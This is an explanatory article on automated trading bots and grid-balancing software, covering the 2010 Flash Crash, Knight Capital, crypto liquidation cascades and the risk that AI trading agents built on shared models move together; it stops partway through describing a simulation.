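# Automated trading and grid balancing: the risks when autonomous systems act together

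## What do trading bots and grid-balancing software do, and where do they meet?

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, currencies, fuels or electricity without a person approving each order. Grid balancing means continuously keeping the electricity that power plants and batteries feed into a network equal to the electricity that customers take out. The two used to have little in common, but both now depend on many programs with separate owners that act faster than people can follow. Some of these programs do both jobs at once.

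A *trading bot* is a program that decides on and places market orders by itself. An *autobidder* writes bids for a power plant or battery and submits them to an electricity market. *Autonomous coordination* occurs when separately run programs act jointly even though no person agreed to it or ordered it. It may be harmless, but it becomes a systemic risk when a problem that would otherwise have affected only one owner can disable the whole market or network.

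### The order book and the market maker

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. A market order trades at the best available price. Zhang, Ridinger and Wozabal (2025), in *Joint Bidding on Intraday and Frequency Containment Reserve Markets*, give an example from electricity trading. One seller offers 22 megawatts (MW) at €37 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and another offers 12 MW at €45. A buyer then sends an order for 29 MW at up to €50. The exchange matches it with the cheapest offer first, so the buyer gets 22 MW at €37 and 7 MW at €45, leaving 5 MW of the second offer in the book.

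The buyer has paid €38.93 on average, but the cheapest remaining offer is now €45. One order has raised the price by €8. If a second program reads the same weather forecast and sends the same order a moment later, it can buy only 5 MW at €45 and must pay more for the rest. This order book has little *liquidity*, which is the amount that traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far.

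Market makers supply liquidity by keeping a buy order and a sell order in the order book at the same time, say at €36.50 and €37. They earn the difference, called the spread, whenever one trader sells to them and another buys from them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that the spread compensates market makers for losses to better-informed traders. When news arrives, every standing quote is immediately out of date, and the fastest trader can trade against it before the market maker withdraws it. Market makers therefore had to be fast to survive, and by the late 2000s high-frequency trading firms, whose programs react in millionths of a second, had taken over market making on most venues. Many of these firms are free to cancel their quotes at any time, so the depth of an order book can change within a fraction of a second.

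### Fixed rules, learned policies and AI agents

*Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), from the Dutch competition and energy regulator ACM, sorts trading programs by the job they do. An execution algorithm carries out a decision that someone has already made, for instance by splitting a large purchase into smaller orders. A signal generator identifies trading opportunities. A trading algorithm combines these two functions and also decides whether to trade at all. EU law has a broader definition, under which trading is algorithmic if a computer sets even one parameter of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human intervention.

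How a program makes its decisions is especially important for understanding how programs come to act together. A program that runs a battery, for example, might buy electricity when the price is low and sell when it is high. With a fixed rule, a person sets the thresholds, such as "charge below €20, discharge above €90", and the program follows them until someone changes them. With reinforcement learning, the designer specifies only the reward, usually profit. The program tries different thresholds, on past data or in a simulated market, and repeats the ones that earned more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that used this method to train a storage unit's thresholds on German order-book data. Nobody chose the resulting thresholds, and the program's owner may be unable to explain them. An AI agent built on a large language model gets a goal in ordinary words, reads news or market data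 and chooses its own steps, which may include calling other programs. Much of its behaviour comes from training that its user had no part in.

ACM's *Use of algorithmic trading on the energy market has increased strongly* describes most algorithms used in energy trading as rule-based, with parameters set by the traders themselves, and says self-learning algorithms are slowly coming into use. Machine learning is more common in finance. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, describes it as widespread in algorithmic trading. The report says fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, and that learned models mostly operate within systems that include human-designed approvals.

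### How much trading is automatic

For electricity, the best figures come from EPEX SPOT, Europe's largest short-term power exchange. Trading programs send it orders automatically through an application programming interface (API). The often-quoted figure that 83% of orders on its continuous market come through APIs describes 2022. It first circulated in S&P Global's *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023), which put the share of traded volume at 59%. *Larger, Closer, Faster, Greener* (Assaad, 2024) presents the exchange's own later figures, which are 86% of traded orders and 68% of volume as of the end of March 2024. The volume share was 44% in 2020.

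An order sent through an API isn't always automatic, because a person can click a button in software that connects through one. Helmut Spindler, head of the trading-software company PowerBot, made this point to S&P Global and guessed that algorithms handled about half of Europe's continuous intraday volume. *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, gives 70% of EPEX volume "via automated systems" in 2024. Its starting figure, 44% in 2020, matches the one for API volume, so it probably counts API volume under another name. Programs therefore probably handle between half and 70% of this market. Official registers are of little help in narrowing that range, because only 671 of the 21,169 energy traders registered with ACER have declared that they use algorithms, and ACER itself contrasts that number with what its surveillance analysts observe.

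These shares apply to the continuous intraday market, which is the smaller part of short-term power trading. EEX Group (2026) reports 241 terawatt-hours on EPEX's intraday markets in 2025, against 676 in its day-ahead auctions, but intraday volume grew faster, by 13% in a year against 3%. Order traffic is much heavier than either volume would suggest. *Ensuring SIDC Continuous Trading Stability Through Effective and Fair Corrective Measures* (2026), by the Nordic power exchange Nord Pool, reports about 87 million updates to the buy side of the Danish and German order books in five days of February 2026, or some 200 a second.

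No single recent figure gives the proportion of share trading done by algorithms. India publishes the clearest data. An editorial in Business Standard put algorithms at roughly 54% of the value of ordinary share trades on the National Stock Exchange by the end of February 2025, and Businessline's *Algorithmic trading market to reach $1.55 billion by 2033* (2026) gives nearly two-thirds for derivatives. For the United States, WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* attributes just over half of share volume to high-frequency firms. It also gives a European range of 24% to 43%, which Flanagan (2014), in *Esma Struggles to Define HFT*, traces to trades from May 2013. The range is wide because people disagree about what counts as high-frequency trading. High-frequency trading is only one kind of algorithmic trading, so the full algorithmic share must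 be higher than these high-frequency figures.

### Why the frequency falls when supply is short

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, in step with the spinning rotors of the generators that produce it. All the large generators on a connected network turn together. The wires store almost nothing, so when customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the missing energy comes out of the motion of the rotors. They slow down, and the frequency falls with them. A surplus speeds them up. The rate of change is

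$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_n}{2HS}\,(P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{out}})$$

Here *f*ₙ is the normal frequency, *S* is the combined rating of the spinning machines, and *H* is the number of seconds their kinetic energy could supply that full rating. If the machines total 300 gigawatts with an *H* of 5 seconds, and a 1-gigawatt plant fails, frequency falls by about 0.017 hertz (Hz) a second. If nothing responds, it is 0.2 Hz too low after 12 seconds, or after 6 seconds with half the spinning mass. Solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and add no spinning mass, although engineers can program them to imitate its effect.

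Even a deviation of two-tenths of a hertz matters, because equipment is built for a narrow frequency band. Large deviations can damage equipment or force the grid operator, which is responsible for balancing supply and demand, to cut customers off. Markets do most of the balancing in advance so that the automatic reserves have little left to correct.

### One delivery hour

Consider the hour from 18:00 to 19:00 on a Wednesday in Germany, and a supplier whose customers should need 100 MW.

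The first auction closes at 8:00 on Tuesday. The four German grid operators use it to buy frequency containment reserve, the fastest kind of backup, in four-hour blocks. Battery owners and power plants offer capacity, and all winners receive the same price.

The day-ahead auction takes place at noon on Tuesday. Sellers and buyers submit offers without seeing each other's, the exchange ranks them by price, and everyone trades at the one price where supply meets demand. Until the autumn of 2025, that price covered a whole hour. According to Energy Connects' *European Power Gets Biggest Shakeup in Years With 15-Minute Trades* (2025), the auction now sets a price for each quarter-hour, so the supplier buys four separate lots of 25 MWh.

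Intraday trading opens on Tuesday afternoon, on an order book like the one above. The evening forecast turns colder and the supplier now expects to need 110 MW, so its program buys 10 MW more. It can keep adjusting until 30 minutes before delivery nationwide, and until 5 minutes before within one grid operator's area. Most corrections for wind and sunshine happen during intraday trading. They are a large part of why firms turned to bots, since a single asset may need dozens of parallel contracts, day and night.

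At 18:07 on Wednesday a power plant fails and the frequency drops to 49.95 Hz. There is no time for trading. Every provider of containment reserve measures the frequency and responds in proportion: nothing within 0.01 Hz of normal, everything it sold at 0.2 Hz and beyond, and between the two

$$P = \frac{\Delta f}{0.2\ \text{Hz}} \times P_{\text{bid}}$$

A battery that sold 10 MW therefore feeds in 2.5 MW. Under the rules that Zhang and colleagues set out, a provider must deliver half its response within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. If the shortage lasts longer, the grid operator calls on secondary reserves to relieve the first group. After five minutes, it calls on tertiary reserves, which people dispatch by hand.

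Payment is the last step. For each settlement period, here 15 minutes, the grid operator compares every company's schedule with its meter readings. Our supplier had bought 27.5 MWh for the first quarter-hour, but its customers used 28.5 MWh. It pays the *imbalance price* for the missing 1 MWh, perhaps €240. That price broadly follows the cost of the reserves the operator had to activate, so it is high when the grid is short. In many countries, a company with a surplus in the same quarter-hour receives the same price, which gives companies a reason to deviate from their schedules on purpose when this helps the grid. This practice, called implicit balancing, has side effects of its own.

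### What an autobidder computes for a battery

A coal plant's bid starts from the price of coal. A battery has no fuel, and what a unit of stored energy is worth at 17:00 depends on what it could earn at 19:00. Every bid thus rests on a forecast. In its simplest form the autobidder chooses how much to charge (*c*) and discharge (*d*) in each period *t* so as to maximise

$$\sum_t p_t\,(d_t - c_t) - \text{wear}, \qquad e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta\,c_t - d_t, \qquad 0 \le e_t \le E$$

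where *p* is the forecast price, *e* the charge level, *E* the battery's capacity and η the share of the energy that survives the round trip. If η is 0.85, charging 10 MWh at €30 costs €300 and yields 8.5 MWh, which sell at €120 for €1,020. The program runs this sum over all the coming periods together, because energy that it sells at six is gone by eight.

On a continuous European market, the program can keep trading after it has made a plan. Suppose it has sold 1 MWh for 18:00 at €120. The price for 20:00 then climbs to €140, while power for 18:00 costs €118. The program buys back the first sale, sells the later hour instead and is €22 better off than if it had kept the original sale. The battery has not yet charged or discharged. Zhang and colleagues base their method on repeating this step each time the order book changes, a strategy traders call "rolling intrinsic".

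Australia's National Electricity Market has no day-ahead auction. Every five minutes, its operator works out which bids meet demand at the lowest cost. A battery's bid has ten price bands for discharging and ten for charging. The owner sets the band prices the day before but can keep moving megawatts between bands. For example, the owner of a 100 MW battery might offer 40 MW at 150 Australian dollars and 60 MW at 900, hoping for an evening price spike. If the spike disappears from the forecast at 16:00, the bidding software, or autobidder, moves the 60 MW into the cheaper band, a change called a *rebid*. *Bidding algorithms*, a WattClarity article by Declan Kelly of the energy company Flow Power, says autobidders may do any mix of estimating when power will be most valuable, writing bids and rebids, fitting the battery into a larger portfolio, and holding back power for reserve duties. Every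 large battery in the market uses such software, and the best-known platforms are Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic. Kelly has an interest in the matter, but it is hard to dispute that battery owners have good reason to rebid often, since a battery can switch from buying to selling almost instantly and runs empty in an hour or two.

### Where markets and the grid meet

A program can now trade on a power exchange much as it does on a stock exchange, by sending orders to an order book through an API. Since early 2023, high-frequency firms have been able to place their servers beside those of EEX, the main European exchange for power futures (Nemcova, 2025). S&P Global (2025) lists algorithmic traders among the exchange's new members. In its study of short-term energy trading, ACM found a growing number of firms whose only business is algorithmic trading. They own no power plants and supply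 no customers. Such a firm can trade power for the same quarter-hour as a wind farm, as long as it resells what it bought before delivery begins.

Batteries physically link trading bots and grid-balancing software. Suppose a 10 MW battery that can hold 20 MWh has sold 8 MW of containment reserve. German rules require enough stored energy, and enough empty room, to run that reserve at full power for 15 minutes. The battery's charge must therefore stay between 2 and 18 MWh, and at most 2 MW remain for trading. Each time the reserve responds to the grid's frequency, the charge drifts, and the program has to buy or sell on the intraday market to bring it back into range. Disturbances on the grid therefore lead to orders on the exchange. Trading also affects the grid, because a jump in the intraday price can make thousands of megawatts of batteries switch from charging to discharging.

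### Three routes to acting together

The simplest route is *common reaction*, in which programs with different owners and designs respond alike to the same price, forecast or headline. None responds to the others, so each would act the same way alone. AFM worries that several high-frequency trading firms may tune their models to the same signals and so reinforce one another's trades. On the grid, the common signal can be the frequency itself, and engineers want a joint response as long as it is the right size.

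*Shared software* produces joint behaviour even when owners believe they have chosen separately. Two batteries run by the same autobidder share a forecasting model and its errors, and receive the same update on the same night. A language model used by many trading firms would have a similar effect. The remedy is more varied software. If half the owners changed vendor, much of the similarity should disappear. Australia's large batteries are an obvious place to look for this joint behaviour, because their owners choose from a fairly short list of autobidders.

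With *learned restraint*, each program does respond to the others. A learning program may find that whenever it undercuts a rival, the rival cuts its price too and both earn less, so it settles on a higher price. Economists call it tacit collusion when prices or profits stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. If the same program faced rivals that always undercut it, it should eventually abandon the higher price, whereas a program that only follows a common signal would not change its behavior.

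It is hard for an outsider to tell from bids alone why batteries act alike. If ten batteries all withhold power until seven in the evening, their operators may be using the same weather forecast or renting the same program, or their software may have learned that waiting earns more.

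## What part have automated traders played in sudden market crashes?

The best-documented case of trading programs causing trouble together is the Flash Crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained almost all of them within a quarter of an hour. No economic news explains either movement, and researchers still disagree about what started the crash.

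### The Flash Crash minute by minute

The official account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released its full findings on 30 September 2010. The report draws partly on an analysis of trading records that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later published as *The Flash Crash* (2017).

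Both works focus on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000 at the time. Share prices tend to follow the E-mini, so disruption in E-mini trading usually spreads to the stock market.

Prices had been falling all day and the order book was already thin. At 14:32 New York time, a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect against a fall in shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

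At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency firms, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and simultaneously sold the underlying shares or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This moved the selling pressure from a futures market in Chicago to the stock exchanges.

High-frequency firms don't hold what they buy for long. Once they had accumulated a few thousand contracts, they began to sell, largely to one another. According to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 14:45:13 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume was enormous, but few of these trades involved anyone who wanted to keep a contract, and the report compared the trading to a game of hot potato.

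Meanwhile the buy orders were disappearing. Many firms had set their systems to pause after an unusually large price move so that staff could check the data. Because the firms had chosen similar limits, their programs stopped at about the same time, a clear case of common reaction. By 14:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

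At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still send and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them until it reopened the market with an auction. Prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the contract rose 6.4%.

Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops below a set level. With hardly any real buyers left, sell orders were matched with placeholder quotes that market makers had posted at absurd prices and never expected to honour. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 14:46, at one cent at 14:49 and at $39.51 by 14:50. One trade in Apple, by contrast, took place at almost $100,000 a share. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more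 than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 14:40 levels.

### How a sell program can speed itself up

Selling in proportion to trading volume is meant to keep a large seller a small part of the market, and heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. But volume measures trades, including the seller's own, so it can be high even when there are few buyers.

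Suppose that other traders exchange *N* = 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own. The program sells *S* contracts a minute, and each of them changes hands *k* times before it reaches someone who keeps it, counting the program's own sale as the first. Total volume *V* is then

$$V_t = N + k\,S_t, \qquad S_t = 0.09\,V_{t-1}$$

The program starts by selling 900 contracts. Its later pace depends on how often other traders pass them on:

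| Minute | Contracts sold if *k* = 1 | if *k* = 5 | if *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |

The number of people who want to keep a contract is the same in all three columns. If every buyer keeps the contract, the program's own sales have a trivial effect on its pace. If each contract passes through five trades, the pace nearly doubles and then levels off. Once 0.09 × *k* exceeds 1, at about 11 trades per contract, sales accelerate every minute until the order is complete or the buyers have gone.

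The real program sold much faster than an ordinary day's volume would have allowed. On the three days before the crash, about 99 E-minis changed hands each second, or 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that, the program would have sold some 530 a minute and finished in two hours and twenty minutes. Instead, it sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. These figures don't show how much of the extra volume came from the program's own sales, because frightened traders also trade a lot. High-frequency firms had a smaller share of volume over all of 6 May than on the days before, 29% against 34%, so they were not the only ones trading more.

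### Did the fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with account numbers for both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how each had behaved, and picked out those that bought and sold constantly on the first three days but ended each day holding almost nothing. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. Then they followed the same accounts through the crash.

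The high-frequency traders and market makers could hold only a small share of the contracts that others were selling. The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers took. Even if every fast trader had stayed at full capacity, other buyers would have had to take most of the excess.

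To test whether the high-frequency traders had changed their behaviour, the researchers also compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. The relationship between the two shifted during the crash for market makers but stayed statistically the same as on the days before for high-frequency traders.

Even the usual behaviour of high-frequency traders can make prices fall faster in a crash. On the days before the crash, they accounted for 34% of the selling directed at the best standing buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that best price dropped. They were good at spotting when the buy orders at a price were about to run out, and they sold to the remaining buyers. In a calm market, this makes the price change a few milliseconds earlier. When almost everyone is selling, it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner, so the price falls faster.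 Shortly before the trading pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier in the crash, and prices dropped sharply as they did so.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The abstract and conclusion of the 2017 version omit this claim and report only that the trading pattern did not change. The later wording is easier to defend, since the statistics describe how holdings and prices moved together and cannot separate cause from effect. Still, the earlier claim is plausible, because sixteen accounts trading as usual can make a crash worse when the rest of the market is behaving differently.

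### The dispute over the trigger

CME disputed the official explanation early on, Fortune (2016) reports. Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex told Euromoney, in *Securities trading*, that the fund's algorithm was not to blame. He said the culprit was a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, exhausting ten levels of buy orders.

In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. He had used a program to fill the sell side of the E-mini book with orders he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. This practice is called spoofing. Fortune puts these orders at about $200 million, more than a fifth of all orders in the period. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*, a court found that his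 conduct had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash. He received a year of home detention after helping prosecutors identify other cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

In a second paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's fake orders caused the crash. They examined the E-mini order book at intervals of a thousandth of a second, including orders that never led to a trade. They found a large surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the market price. On the days they sampled, a surplus at such distant prices had almost no bearing on where the price went next. They found the official account consistent with their data. They could not rule out that some programs were scanning for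 such imbalances and withdrew because of them, since nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked. They also remark that the market would be alarmingly fragile if so small a trader could have had so large an effect.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the moment the crash started, and that the delay grew to 90 seconds. The recovery began soon after the reporting system started to label these trades as delayed. The paper leaves open whether the rush of trading simply overloaded the system, or whether the delay also helped to cause the crash because traders pulled out when they could no longer trust the prices on their screens.

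A third paper, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, locates the weakness in the links between markets. A dozen exchanges traded the same US shares, and arbitrageurs kept prices aligned across them. Just before the crash this link broke down, and the first shares affected were the first to fall. Yueshen's article for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, describes the result for Waddell & Reed. At the widest gap, E-minis were offered at more than 1% below the bid for SPY, which tracks the same index. The program, cut off from buyers elsewhere, kept selling in the cheaper market, and it sold most of its 75,000 contracts after the link broke. Yueshen estimates the cost to the fund at between $99 million and $230 million.

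The evidence that the large order triggered the crash is stronger than the evidence for any other trigger. The order's size matches the measured imbalance, and two teams using different data found that it was enough, or nearly enough, to cause the crash. But it could have done so only in a market where buyers could disappear within minutes, and the fund could not have known how close the market was to that point.

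### Knight Capital and Citigroup: errors inside one firm

A program can also disrupt a market on its own. In late July 2012 the US broker Knight Capital began installing new code on the system that split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, as Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Old code on that server was supposed to stop sending smaller orders once the original was filled, but Knight had earlier moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the code.

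When customers' orders reached the server on 1 August, it kept sending orders without stopping. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Other firms' programs traded with Knight's as they would have with any willing buyer or seller. A working counter on one machine would have prevented this, but a more varied mix of software across the market would not.

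The European flash crash of 2 May 2022 began with a typing error. A trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm. Better Regulation, a legal-information service, notes that the trader was able to override the pop-up warnings and cancelled the order only after $1.4 billion of shares had been sold. Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) links those sales to the sudden fall in European stocks. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, another UK regulator, fined it a further £33.9 million, partly for breaches of its rules on algorithmic trading, according to its *Final Notice*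 (2024).

The algorithm worked normally, but the instruction it carried out was absurd. It limited the damage because it was designed to spread sales over the rest of the day, so less than 1% of the order it received had reached the market when the trader stopped it. By contrast, Waddell & Reed's program carried out a genuine order recklessly fast, selling $1.9 billion in 13 minutes.

### Forced selling in crypto markets

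In October 2025 most of the automatic selling came from exchanges. Much crypto trading takes place in perpetual futures, contracts without an end date that let a trader gain or lose on a large position after depositing a small part of its value. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains the arithmetic. A trader who deposits $1,000 against a $10,000 position has nothing left once the price falls by 10%. To avoid having to cover further losses, the exchange automatically sells the position before or around that point, without asking the trader, which is called liquidation. If thousands of traders have borrowed on similar terms, their positions are liquidated at similar prices, and each forced sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

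On 10 October 2025 the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Crypto exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest single-day total in crypto's history according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Bitcoin fell to 18% below its record high.

When a losing trader's deposit does not cover the loss, some exchanges close the positions of winning traders, a practice called auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) describes it as widespread that day, on Binance and Hyperliquid among others. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that it affected $2.05 billion of positions on Hyperliquid alone, mostly in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC. An early wave hit mainly smaller tokens, and a larger wave later hit Bitcoin, Ether and other major coins. The practice keeps the exchange solvent, but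 it can hurt careful traders. Someone who had bought on one exchange and sold on another to cancel out the risk could have the profitable position closed and be left with the losing one.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the chain reaction as "subcritical branching", which means that each liquidation set off fewer than one further liquidation on average. Such a chain dies out on its own, as in the first two columns of the table above, but it can still multiply the original shock. If every $100 of forced sales caused another $80, the total would be five times the first round. This suggests that the tariff news and the broad sell-off caused more of the crash than they would have in a runaway loop. However, the measurement covers only one case. The trade-by-trade record behind it begins only in May 2025, and Binance no longer publishes its individual liquidations,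 as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out. The study appeared in August 2026, and its list of seven major crypto cascades ends in October 2025.

Liquidation is closer to the stop-loss orders of 2010 than to high-frequency trading. Slower traders would not have prevented the selling, because it follows from a rule that every customer accepts when opening a position, and larger deposits would have helped more.

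### Does the liquidity last?

On ordinary days, trading programs make it cheaper to trade. The classic evidence is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best quotes automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier. It switched groups of stocks over on different dates, so the three economists could compare stocks that had changed with stocks that had not. More algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads, mainly for large companies' stocks, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

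A narrow spread reflects the cost of small trades in normal conditions, so a large seller can't use it to judge how much the market can absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on economic models in which market makers pay a cost for being present all day, and so keep only enough capacity for the usual flow of orders. A sudden excess of sellers exhausts that capacity, and the price must drop far enough to attract other buyers. No one in the E-mini market was obliged to keep quoting, and some accounts that had made markets earlier in the week did not trade at all on 6 May.

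Fast traders may also make slower ones less willing to stay in the market. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that market makers will hold smaller positions if faster traders repeatedly react to price changes before them, which leaves less of a buffer when the market is under stress. They could not measure this effect because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results came out.

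Depth also took longer to recover than the spread. The futures industry association FIA reported from a meeting of the regulators' advisory committee that the E-mini's spread returned to normal soon after the five-second pause, while the quantity on offer at the best five prices stayed much lower than before the crash. A small investor could again trade at almost no cost, but another order like Waddell & Reed's would have met even fewer buyers than the first.

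## Would AI trading agents built on the same models all move together?

In the Flash Crash, many firms' systems paused together because they had similar settings. AI agents could make such coincidences common, since most of them run on models from a handful of companies. Researchers call this *model monoculture*. The fear is that agents with the same underlying model, reading the same news and prices, will make the same mistakes and so buy the same things. When bad news arrived, they would interpret it alike and sell together, and the falling price would prompt further sales.

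The evidence is strongest for the beginning of this chain. According to figures cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and three providers received 88% of business spending on model access in late 2025. Models from different companies also tend to agree. Chen and colleagues, cited by Kohli, found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment, where 1 would mean that they always moved in step. They also found that language models projected recent returns into the future about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. A program that does this buys what has just risen and sells what has just fallen.

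How agents with similar opinions would actually trade is much less clear.

### August 2007: similar portfolios, separate software

Investors can crowd into the same trades without sharing any software. In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that used statistical models to choose US shares suffered sudden and very large losses. Each fund bought shares its model rated cheap and bet against shares it rated expensive, in roughly equal amounts, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would matter little. The funds kept their models secret from one another, but they had built them from the same price histories and much of the same academic research, and they ended up with similar portfolios.

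The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, whose study Kohli cites, concluded that the trouble probably began when one large fund had to sell quickly. It sold shares that the other funds owned and bought back shares that they had bet against, so the other funds lost money on both. Many had borrowed to enlarge their positions. As losses mounted, they had to shrink those positions by making the same trades as the first fund, which caused more losses at other funds. Khandani and Lo gauged the effect with a simple strategy of the same type, buying recent losers and selling recent winners. Without borrowing, it would have lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on the 10th. A fund that had borrowed heavily and sold out on the 9th missed the recovery after taking the loss.

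The start of this didn't show in the S&P 500, which rose on both 7 and 8 August. The case also weakens a common reply to worries about herding, that contrarian traders will buy what everyone else is selling. Khandani and Lo's test strategy was itself contrarian. Contrarians steady a market only if they still have money to spend and haven't all borrowed against the same positions.

### How many independent opinions would the agents have?

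Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulated stock market in which AI agents manage the savings of ordinary investors, an arrangement Kohli calls the "agentic wealth layer". Every trading day, the agents form views on the shares of 20 large US companies, check their clients' risk and send orders. In the baseline scenario, they manage 5% of the market's value. Kohli assumed this figure because there are no data yet on the real percentage.

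An agent's view has a part common to all models, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to its client, plus a tendency to extrapolate recent returns. Leaving extrapolation aside, let *h* be the client-specific share of the variation in views. Of what remains, let ρ be the share common to all providers. *H* is the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider. The average correlation between two clients' views is then

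$$r = (1-h)\,[\rho + (1-\rho)H]$$

and a very large number of clients behaves like 1/*r* independent investors.

Kohli uses 0.66 for *H*, calculated from chatbot usage figures, and 0.48 for ρ, based on an estimate by Ross and colleagues of how much trading behaviour different models share. With *h* at 0.4, *r* comes to 0.49, so however many clients the agents serve, their opinions vary like those of about two people. Splitting the clients among a huge number of equal providers would bring *H* close to zero, but that number would rise only to 3.5, because the models resemble one another whoever supplies them, which sets a floor on correlation.

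The weakest number here is *h*, which has no measured source. People differ in age, tax position and appetite for risk, and an agent that considers these differences should advise them differently. If clients' own circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation instead of 40%, the same formula would give six independent investors. That is still very few for a service with millions of customers, so the floor holds even under generous assumptions about personal advice.

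Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result using different mathematics. They treat a shared model as a common exposure that adding more agents does not reduce, and conclude that the remedy is to limit dependence on any single model before trouble starts. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names. They describe their numerical values as illustrative.

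### From similar opinions to simultaneous selling

Kohli's second formula describes selling that feeds on itself, as the crypto liquidations of October 2025 did. Suppose that every 1% fall in prices triggers automatic sales that push prices down by a further κ%. A first fall of Δ*p*₀ then grows to

$$\frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}$$

When κ is 0.5, a 4% fall grows to 8%. The value of κ rises with the share of the market that agents manage, and once it reaches 1, the selling no longer dies out.

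Two automatic rules produce these sales in the simulation. Half the agents follow a volatility target. For a client with 60% of their savings in shares, the target is 12% a year. If measured volatility climbs to 16%, the agent cuts the holding to 12/16 of its normal size, selling a quarter of the shares. Three in ten agents have a drawdown control, which sells half the shares when the portfolio falls 15% from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after a big market move, so more agents revise their portfolios then. All of them trade at once instead of spreading orders over several days.

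To make the market realistic, Kohli drew returns from the 1990–2022 histories of 20 S&P 500 companies, in blocks averaging 20 days so that turbulent days stayed together. The effect of an order on the price follows the square-root law, which researchers have found in many markets, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Kohli also tuned the agents to replace about a full portfolio's worth of shares each year, somewhat more than the 75% measured among real households.

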